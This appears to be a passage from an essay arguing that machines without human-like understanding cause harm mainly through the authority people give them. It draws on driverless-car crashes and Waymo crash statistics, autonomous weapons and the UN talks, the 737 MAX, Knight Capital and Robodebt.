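The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws nearly the opposite lesson from Searle and Saba, who took a machine's lack of understanding as a reason not to fear it. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, an essay for The New York Times (2018), she wrote that AI systems "sorely lack the essence of human intelligence", by which she meant the ability to understand what situations mean. She took the phrase "barrier of meaning" from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash through it. In the abstract of a talk, *The Barrier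 of Meaning*, she adds that these systems' internal representations do not capture the rich meanings that people bring to perception. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2020) suggests that this lack may explain why the systems are limited in generality and reliability.

The argument, applied to driving, is that nobody can list in advance everything that might happen on a road, and people cope with unlisted events because they know what things are and how they tend to behave. The introduction to Preposterous Universe's *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense* gives the example of knowing that a tree won't walk across the street. A system without such knowledge can handle what its designers or training data covered, but outside that it may fail in ways no person would. On this view, the lack of understanding is itself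 dangerous, because people will use the system in situations it can't interpret.

The Tempe crash only partly supports the argument. A driver who couldn't tell whether she was seeing a pedestrian or a cyclist would still have seen something crossing the road, and wouldn't have treated it as a new object each time she changed her mind. But jaywalking was foreseeable, and the remedy was ordinary engineering. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed it to predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere, and removed the one-second suppression of braking. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. These changes gave the program more functional understanding of pedestrians without requiring it to grasp what a person is.

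Mitchell could answer that engineers made these changes after a death, and that the changes cover only the kind of gap that caused it. The San Francisco crash is better evidence for her view. The software handled the ordinary part of the scene correctly but failed when something unusual happened. A driver who had just seen a woman land in front of the car would know, without a special rule, that she might be underneath it.

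A crude rule would have protected her without any concept of a body. If Cruise had programmed its cars to stay put after any contact until a person had checked, the car would not have dragged her, but Cruise's cars would also have blocked the road after every trivial bump. Uber faced the same choice when it decided whether to brake on every alarm. A machine that can't distinguish real emergencies from false ones has to stop too often or too seldom, and better understanding, at least of the functional kind, would make that trade-off less severe. This seems to me the most defensible reading of Mitchell's argument, and it implies that understanding can improve safety but isn't the only way to do so.

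### Crash rates against human drivers

Both crashes also involved people who had the concepts the software lacked. The operator in Tempe knew what a pedestrian was, but she was watching television. In San Francisco, a human driver hit the woman first. Whether a machine is the more dangerous driver overall depends on how often it fails because it lacks a concept, compared with how often people fail to use the concepts they have.

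The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Operators of driverless cars must report even trivial collisions, which human drivers rarely report. To make the records comparable, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read each driverless incident report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They compared the cars of one company, Waymo, with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

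Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, and IIHS puts its rate of injury crashes 81 per cent lower. The reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher, based on only about 555,000 miles. Many people never report crashes that they should, so the method probably underestimates the human crash rate.

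Waymo publishes figures for a longer period, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The company raises the benchmark to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that it assumes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be roughly 74 per cent lower. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected at the benchmark rate over the same distance.

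These are Waymo's figures about its own product, but it releases the underlying data so that others can check them. Waymo researchers also published an earlier version of the analysis in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found no significant increase in any of 11 types of crash.

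Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they rear-ended human drivers, and Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, according to IIHS data reported by Smart Cities Dive. This is evidence against the suspicion that driverless cars brake so oddly that other drivers run into them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint by Jang (2026), examines the mix of crashes across all US operators, an approach that requires no mileage data but does not measure how often the cars crash. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, whereas for human drivers the two numbers were equal.

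Eric Teoh, the IIHS study's lead author, says in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that the cars are safer because they don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the institute knows, don't speed. People do all three even though they understand what a pedestrian is. A machine can therefore lack human understanding, make some errors that no attentive person would make, and still injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, because distracted and drunk drivers injure so many.

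That answers the claim that a driver without human understanding must be more dangerous than a person, but not Mitchell's narrower claim about unfamiliar situations. The IIHS comparison excluded freeways, and Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snowfall. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over sober, attentive drivers would presumably be smaller. Waymo says it cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for that group because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

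Waymo's record also isn't evidence that other companies' software is safe. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other operator had published enough mileage. A gap in one company's software can be present in every car that runs it. All of Uber's Volvo test cars had the same software as the one in Tempe, so on the night of the crash none of them could anticipate a pedestrian crossing where there was no crosswalk.

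## Weapons that select targets without a concept of life

Unlike a driverless car that hits a pedestrian, an autonomous weapon may kill someone while working exactly as its designers intended. Once a person has activated it, the weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving that particular strike. It can do this with no better concept of a person than Uber's car had. Many lawyers, campaigners and UN officials see that as a reason to ban such weapons or restrict them tightly.

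### From a sensor reading to an attack

People first decide what should count as a target and describe it in terms a sensor can measure. Human Rights Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), calls this description a target profile and gives weight, heat and sound as examples of properties that may represent a person. After the weapon is activated, its software compares camera images, radar signatures or heat shapes from its sensors with the profile. If it finds a match, the weapon fires.

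*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (A News, 2026) explains that the operator may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Some of these weapons use no AI at all. Landmines are among the crudest related weapons. Their target profile is a weight, and a child may be heavy enough to match it.

Some newer drones carry software trained on thousands of images to recognise categories such as "military truck" and "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The label "person" is grounded in Harnad's sense, because actual people trigger it. But if engineers swapped the words "person" and "truck" throughout the program, the weapon would still attack the same targets. No step in the program represents the person as alive or the attack as killing them.

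People keep varying degrees of control over this sequence. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set out the usual terms in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council (Heyns, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*). A human "in the loop" makes the targeting decisions, while a human "on the loop" only watches and can override the machine. Heyns warned that the override may not work in practice, because the machine reacts far faster than its supervisor, who may also lack access to the information behind its choice. He thought a weapon with such an override was effectively autonomous.

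### The error argument and the dignity argument

Heyns asked all states to suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules for them. He objected that the machines would make mistakes, and that being killed by one wrongs a person even when it makes no mistake. People often treat these objections as one.

The error argument starts from the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Heyns doubted that a machine could reliably tell whether a soldier was surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In many modern conflicts, combatants wear no uniform and can be identified only by their conduct, so a machine would have to interpret people's intentions. Weighing harm against advantage is harder still, because the value of a target changes from hour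 to hour and lawyers explain the rule with phrases like "common sense" and "good faith", which are difficult to turn into a program.

Human Rights Watch extends the argument to policing. Protesters may carry gas masks or mock weapons, and an officer judges whether someone is a threat by their tone of voice and facial expression. An officer can also talk a person down. The organisation thinks a machine is unlikely ever to read people as well as a person does, but this is a forecast and could be wrong.

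According to the error argument, these weapons lack functional understanding. A weapon needs to track who is surrendering and predict who is about to shoot, and it can do this more or less well. Heyns accepted that a machine might already meet the legal standard in some settings, such as when it only returns fire on a traditional battlefield. It might fail in others, such as when it has to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. The error argument is therefore a stronger case for limiting where armies use these weapons than for banning them completely.

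The dignity argument would apply even if the weapons were perfectly accurate. Heyns said that if autonomous weapons could obey the law and would save lives overall, people would still have to ask whether it was inherently wrong to let machines choose whom to kill. He believed that a human being has to make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. Machines, he wrote, "lack morality and mortality". His objection covers enemy soldiers, whom the laws of war permit an army to kill, as well as civilians.

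Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot recognise the worth of a life, has none of the empathy that makes most people reluctant to kill, and treats its target as a set of data points. Developers decide what will count as a target long before the attack, when nobody in particular is in danger, so no one ever considers the individual who dies. On this view, respect for a person depends on how the decision to kill is made, as well as on whether it is correct.

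Here the missing element is conscious understanding, or something close to it, which better sensors would not supply. The International Committee of the Red Cross has asked for bans that roughly match the two arguments. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

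Older weapons pose a difficulty for the dignity argument, because an artillery shell has no concept of life either, and the gunner may never see the people it kills. Heyns could answer that the gunner chose to fire at that place and time. But a commander who activates an autonomous weapon also makes a choice, and Heyns acknowledged that people stay in a "wider loop" in which they set the goals and switch the machine on. Defenders of the argument therefore have to say how specific the human decision must be. A person might approve an attack on one man, on one building, or on anyone carrying a rifle in a certain valley during the next hour, and it is hard to say how broad the approval can be before it no longer respects the victim.

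### The case for machines that follow the rules

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks a machine could obey the laws of war without grasping the value of life. He proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to make sure they comply with those laws. The idea is plausible because a machine can follow a rule without knowing why it exists. For example, a robot could obey an order not to fire on ambulances by detecting them, without caring about the patients.

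Heyns fairly set out the case for these weapons. Supporters say robots should be compared with human soldiers, who often behave badly. Robots would not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice. They do not rape, and they would not torture anyone unless programmed to. A frightened soldier who meets a stranger may shoot at once, but a robot could move closer and hold its fire until the stranger shot at it. It could also record everything it did. Some lawyers have even suggested that armies might have a duty to use such machines if the machines complied with the law better than soldiers do.

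*The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece in Help Net Security, argues that autonomous AI weapons threaten civilians but are not necessarily unlawful or unethical. Its author expects responsible governments to use them to protect their own troops and strike military targets more precisely, and wants an enforceable ban on aiming them at civilians.

One reply is that a governor can enforce only rules whose conditions the machine can detect. "Do not fire on ambulances" may be such a rule, but "do not cause excessive harm to civilians" is not, at least so far. Some experts would therefore have a commander judge whether harm to civilians would be excessive and leave the remaining checks to the machine.

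Heyns also pointed out that a weapon could make each war less deadly and still increase the total number of deaths, because governments that risk none of their own soldiers may fight more often. He also worried about who would answer for an unlawful killing. Commanders are criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about, but they may not understand a weapon's program well enough to foresee what it will do, and there may be no single programmer who understands it either.

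His most interesting reply is that the law sets a minimum, and soldiers sometimes exceed it by showing mercy to an enemy they could lawfully kill. A machine built to meet the legal standard would never do this. Human Rights Watch cites a retired US Army Ranger who studied killing in combat and found that many soldiers die before they can overcome their resistance to it.

Whether soldiers' mercy saves more people than their panic and anger kill is an empirical question. The IIHS researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because they had mileage and crash records for both. Nobody can make the same comparison for weapons, because armies seldom disclose how far people were involved in a particular attack. If machines turned out to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, supporters of the dignity argument would have to say that having a human make the decision was worth the extra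 deaths. Many people would find this hard to accept, but Heyns accepted it when he said that the objection, if sound, overrides every other consideration.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at them, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, investigated the shootings and the system's overall performance.

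The army had deployed the Patriots to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. On March 22, a Royal Air Force Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew fired, and both men in the aircraft died. In the other case, the system classified an American fighter as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, nobody in the air died. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the fighter bombed the Patriot's radar in response.

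The crew that shot down the Tornado had one direct way to check the label, which was to send a coded radio query to the identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder that military aircraft carry. The War Zone's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* reports that the battery did send a query. But the Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because it had lost power, although according to FlightGlobal (2004) it seemed to the airmen to be working normally. A missile would not have answered either, so the lack of a reply was consistent with the wrong label.

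The crew had little other information to rely on. British investigators listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from the wider network, not that it launched its own missiles. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Its closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

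The investigations emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules. The UK Ministry of Defence also listed the criteria by which the Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the crew's training. The American panel described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said the army had trained operators to trust the software. A crew facing a barrage of missiles would need to work that way, because it would have no time to question each alarm.

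However, Iraq fired few missiles. The Patriots engaged nine, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. Nuclear early-warning systems have the same problem in a more extreme form.

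The Patriot still did its main job. The panel counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the incoming missiles did any damage. It recommended more operator control, a reliable IFF system and better links between batteries. The last two matter as much as the first because an operator who sees only the machine's label cannot correct it.

The crew that fired on the Tornado understood what a human life is, but they thought they were shooting at an object with nobody inside. Their concept of life could not protect the two airmen once the software had misclassified the aircraft. A concept of life in the software would not have helped either unless the software could also distinguish an aircraft from a missile. The case therefore supports the error argument but adds little to the dignity argument. It also shows how a human can fire the weapon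 while the machine effectively selects the target, as Heyns later warned.

### Autonomous targeting in recent wars

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays The New York Times' reporting on the attack. Ukrainian officers and the experts who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its own software had then picked the exact target. The target was most likely a set of propane tanks, according to International Business Times.

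The investigators inferred that the drone was autonomous because drones recovered in the region carried a small Nvidia computer suited to image recognition but no communication antennas, so a distant pilot could not have steered them to the end of their flight. The computer is an ordinary commercial product. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that resellers offer it.

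All of this evidence comes from one side in the war, and "fully autonomous" may be too strong. Kateryna Bondar, who studies Russian drones at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that such technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation (Newsbeast, *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*). According to the investigators, people chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and having a concept of life did not stop them from sending the drone there.

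Most reported cases involve less autonomy than this, or an unknown amount. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), many drones in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach. The UN attributed more than 80 per cent of Sudan's 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes. That figure covers all drones, so it doesn't show how many people semi-autonomous ones hurt.

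Journalists have reported that the Israeli military used software called Lavender and The Gospel to recommend lists of people and places to attack in Gaza. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, published by campaigners, puts the lists at up to 37,000 targets and presents them as part of the rise of autonomous weapons. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) cautions against equating software that helps people identify targets with weapons that carry out attacks themselves. The distinction matters legally, but it matters less to a person on the list if an officer approves each name without examining it. How carefully officers examined the names is also disputed.

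The United States has used similar software in its war on Iran. Pentagon investigators have since faulted flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and excessive reliance on Palantir's AI system Maven, according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*. American policy may nevertheless be moving towards more autonomy. In 2013 Heyns praised a Defense Department directive that required autonomous weapons to leave commanders "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. A January 2026 memo apparently removed this requirement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

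### The UN talks in late 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has no protocol on autonomous weapons. The general laws of war apply to them, but many states also want specific rules.

In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed by consensus on a list of elements for a possible agreement. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft they were discussing set out what people must do and did not require a weapon to understand anything. A responsible chain of command would oversee each system, only a human could change its targets or mission, and someone had to be able to switch it off. The draft also provided for limits on the area,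 duration, kind of target and number of attacks. It did not ban weapons that target people, although Human Rights Watch wanted it to.

In October, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on an agreement. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

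That majority could not decide the outcome, because the convention works by consensus. Its members met in Geneva from November 16 and finished early on November 21 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the proceedings and that the United States also opposed binding rules. Ukraine was among the states willing to accept a protocol, although its forces use such weapons.

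The members gave the experts two more years to draft an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity.

Shortly before the conference, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, argued for a treaty. He said that machines "cannot understand the value of human life" and concluded that they should never have the power to decide whether a person lives (Common Dreams, *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*). Searle and Brooks had used much the same premise in the debate over superintelligence to tell people not to worry.

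Both conclusions can be right, because Searle was asking whether a computer would set out to kill people by itself, and Türk was asking what happens when people arm one. Searle's example of robots that a conscious person programs to kill everyone in sight falls under Türk's question. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier similarly locates the danger in the actuator. The lack of a concept of life might be reassuring in a machine that has no weapon and no way to get one, but it is alarming in an armed machine, because nothing else in the machine will supply a reason to hold fire if its designers have left one out.

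## Narrow systems given authority to act

Many unarmed automated systems can move money, steer aircraft or send official demands without anyone approving each act. Dennett, Lanier and the psychologist Gary Marcus have each argued that this authority is a more pressing danger than machine intelligence. They disagree about what makes it dangerous, and so about what people should limit.

### Dennett, Marcus and Lanier

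In *The Singularity*, an essay for Edge (2015), Dennett warned that fear of superintelligent machines distracted people from the nearer danger of handing over control to "artificial agents that can't think". Each step towards this makes sense by itself. A calculator is faster than pencil and paper, and a navigation system keeps track of a driver's position better than she can. Dennett argued that once a diagnostic system is more reliable than any doctor, doctors will have a moral duty to use it, and one who defies it will invite a malpractice suit.

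He saw nothing wrong with this as long as people remember the machine's limitations and keep up their own skills. He doubted they would remember, because people have credited programs with too much understanding ever since Eliza, an early chatbot. He concluded that the real danger was that people would give "basically clueless" machines authority "far beyond their competence".

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), Marcus worried about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable software that many people use and that has wide access to the world. He wrote that people of ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history, and that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. His example that spring was Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool. He also worried that criminals could use language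 models to produce more frauds, and more convincing ones. In a talk for Big Think, Marcus compared AI with people in the White House, whose power matters more than their intelligence.

Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, imagined that somebody finds a way to 3-D-print small, cheap assassination drones. Teenagers or terrorists might print large numbers of them and kill people at random, or an AI program might take over the printers and do the same. Lanier thought it made no difference which happened, because "the part that causes the problem is the actuator". With enough drones, even a random process could direct them. He concluded that society has to control dangerous devices whoever or whatever directs them, and that talk of AI taking over helps technologists avoid this political problem.

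Suppose engineers replace a drone's unreliable software with a version that makes far fewer mistakes. On Dennett's view the drone becomes less dangerous, because its competence comes closer to matching the authority it has been given. Marcus could expect fewer accidents but no less danger from criminals who get hold of it. On Lanier's view nothing important has changed as long as the drones are still cheap and lethal. Dennett's argument therefore implies that we can make a system safer by either improving or restricting it, while Lanier's implies that we can only restrict it.

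### The parts of authority

To compare systems, it helps to divide authority into parts that people can limit separately:

- which acts the system may perform
- how fast it performs them
- how many people or how much money it affects
- who can veto its acts
- how much of the result anyone can undo

Programs that do the same calculation can have very different authority. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* distinguishes programs that guide an official through the relevant facts, programs that recommend a decision, and programs that make it. A supervisor's power to veto a decision also varies. As Heyns warned about weapons, a supervisor with too little time or information can't really use it.

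If a system repeats similar acts, the damage it does is roughly

share of acts that are wrong × acts per minute × minutes until someone stops it × harm per wrong act × share of the harm that nobody can undo.

The machine's understanding affects the first term, and the parts of authority affect the rest. Because the terms multiply, a system that is rarely wrong can still do great damage if it acts quickly and nobody can stop it. For the same reason, a strict limit on one part can make up for a weakness in another. The estimate assumes that the system doesn't react to people's attempts to stop it.

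### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames design flaws, management failures and regulatory lapses by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Flight-control software called MCAS was central to both crashes.

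Boeing had mounted the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the wing. If the angle becomes too great, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The MCAS software was meant to compensate for the change in handling. When a sensor on the nose indicated a high angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down.

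Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at higher speeds and in unusual manoeuvres, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The software could also activate repeatedly, and it still read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight.

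In both crashes, a faulty sensor falsely reported a high angle of attack. MCAS responded correctly to that reading by pushing the nose down. It read only one of the plane's two sensors, so it couldn't detect a disagreement between them. It also didn't treat the pilots' pulling back on the controls as a sign that something was wrong. In the first crash, it activated more than 20 times while the crew tried to counteract it.

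The pilots could override MCAS using the procedure for a stabilizer that moves when it shouldn't, but they had to recognise the problem first. On the day its managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual and training materials. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never passed that finding to the FAA. The company maintains that it told the FAA about MCAS many times, including its wider operating range.

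Boeing had already built a more limited version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick. Comparing two sensors would have been the most direct protection for the MAX, because a single bad reading set off MCAS in each crash. It would also have given the software a little more functional understanding. The FAA later required input from two sensors before the aircraft could fly again, according to KSL's *US House report*. Limiting MCAS to one activation would have reduced its authority and probably also helped, since the committee attributes the final dives to repeated movements of the stabilizer.

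### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital made about 4 million unwanted trades in 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than $460 million on them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how this happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. The trades came from a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the markets.

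SMARS once included a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had completed the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that once switched Power Peg on. A technician didn't install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

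When orders carrying the flag arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders to the market. It turned 212 small customer orders into nearly 1,500 trades a second. The average trade cost Knight only about $115.

Knight's router, SMARS, computed where to send each order, but it couldn't track how much of the customer's order it had already completed. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete but couldn't pass this information to SMARS.

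Knight's staff could have intervened. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw enormous positions building, but their monitoring screen didn't display the firm's limits, lagged when trading was heavy and couldn't block orders.

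Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but it hadn't linked the limit to any system that could stop the trades. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. At the average rate, these positions together would have passed $2 million in under a second, so an automatic block at that point would have kept the loss small. A program that compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in would also have detected the fault.

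In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) said was its first under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the common name for a series of Australian programs that raised debts against people who had received welfare payments. Services Australia, the agency responsible, says the scheme had several versions with different official names. A royal commission investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

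Australian law based welfare payments on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Robodebt compared the income people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone didn't explain a difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt from the result.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, which the system spreads over 26 fortnights at $500 each. Suppose the rules let her earn $150 a fortnight before reducing her benefit by 50 cents for each additional dollar. The system would calculate an overpayment of $175 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $2,275 in all, although she owed nothing.

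The system could not represent when she had earned the money. According to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who reported to the commission, the method in effect assumed that many people had stable earnings all year, which was especially unlikely for students. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's finding that the software consisted of fixed rules and would keep operating the same way until somebody changed them.

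Welfare officers had used income comparisons for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year to examine. Before raising a debt, they contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt set out to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and its savings depended on removing most of these manual checks. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) reports the commission's finding that, during the main online phase, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts or notifying people of them.

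Recipients had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Only about 40 per cent of the people in the pilot programs made contact. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online.

From 2015 to 2019, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered over $750 million from 381,000 of them, or about $2,000 each. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to cancel the debts it had calculated by averaging. Repaying the money could not undo years of distress. In *Final report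 of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's finding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

The older practice would have prevented most of this harm. If the software had only selected files for an officer to review, and the officer had needed evidence of fortnightly earnings before raising a debt, the student would have been asked about the earnings instead of being billed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have a clear way to challenge automated decisions and that the government publish the rules behind them. It also suggested a body to audit such systems.

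But the software did roughly what officials wanted. In 2014 government lawyers had warned that averaging might be unlawful, and the proposal that went to Cabinet falsely said that the method of assessing income wouldn't change. Robodebt is therefore better evidence about the authority people give machines than about malfunctions.

### How the three cases compare

| Part of authority | 737 MAX | Knight Capital | Robodebt |
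|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted acts | push the nose down, repeatedly | trade shares with the firm's money | calculate debts and notify people |
| Speed | more than 20 activations in one short flight | nearly 1,500 trades a second | notices over more than four years |
| Scale | everyone on the aircraft | 154 stocks | more than 400,000 people |
| Veto | pilots, with seconds to diagnose the fault | staff with a slow screen that couldn't block orders | recipients, who had to prove their earnings |
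| Undoing it | impossible after the crash | possible only at a large loss | refunds, but no remedy for the distress |

Knight's failure was so expensive because it happened quickly, but Robodebt did its damage slowly. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years. There were also warnings before the Boeing and Knight failures. A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor would leave MCAS vulnerable, and Knight's system had sent its 97 emails. These warnings had no effect because none of them could stop the systems or force anyone to stop them.

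The cases support Dennett's version of the thesis better than a simple rule that authority matters and intelligence doesn't. Better information, from a second sensor, a working counter or fortnightly payslips, would also have prevented the harm in each case. Boeing's tanker doesn't isolate the effect of authority, because its MCAS had both tighter limits and more sensors. The MAX redesign is the clearest example of a mismatch, because Boeing increased the software's authority about fourfold but left it dependent on one sensor.

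### Ordinary software and AI

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Raymond Sun, a lawyer, who says Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". MCAS and Knight's router weren't either, in the sense that all three followed rules people had written. Nataliya Ilyushina, in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, attributes Robodebt's failure to people who misjudged the machine's limits. A critic could therefore say that all three are ordinary software failures, with lessons for managers and testers but none about AI.

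The critic is right that these cases don't show how often AI systems will make mistakes. They also don't show that wide authority usually leads to harm, because investigators studied these systems only after something had gone badly wrong. But they do count against the claim that a machine needs human-like understanding or general intelligence to hurt people, and they are stronger evidence because the software was so simple. Ilyushina's diagnosis also fits Dennett's argument, which was always about people giving machines too much authority.

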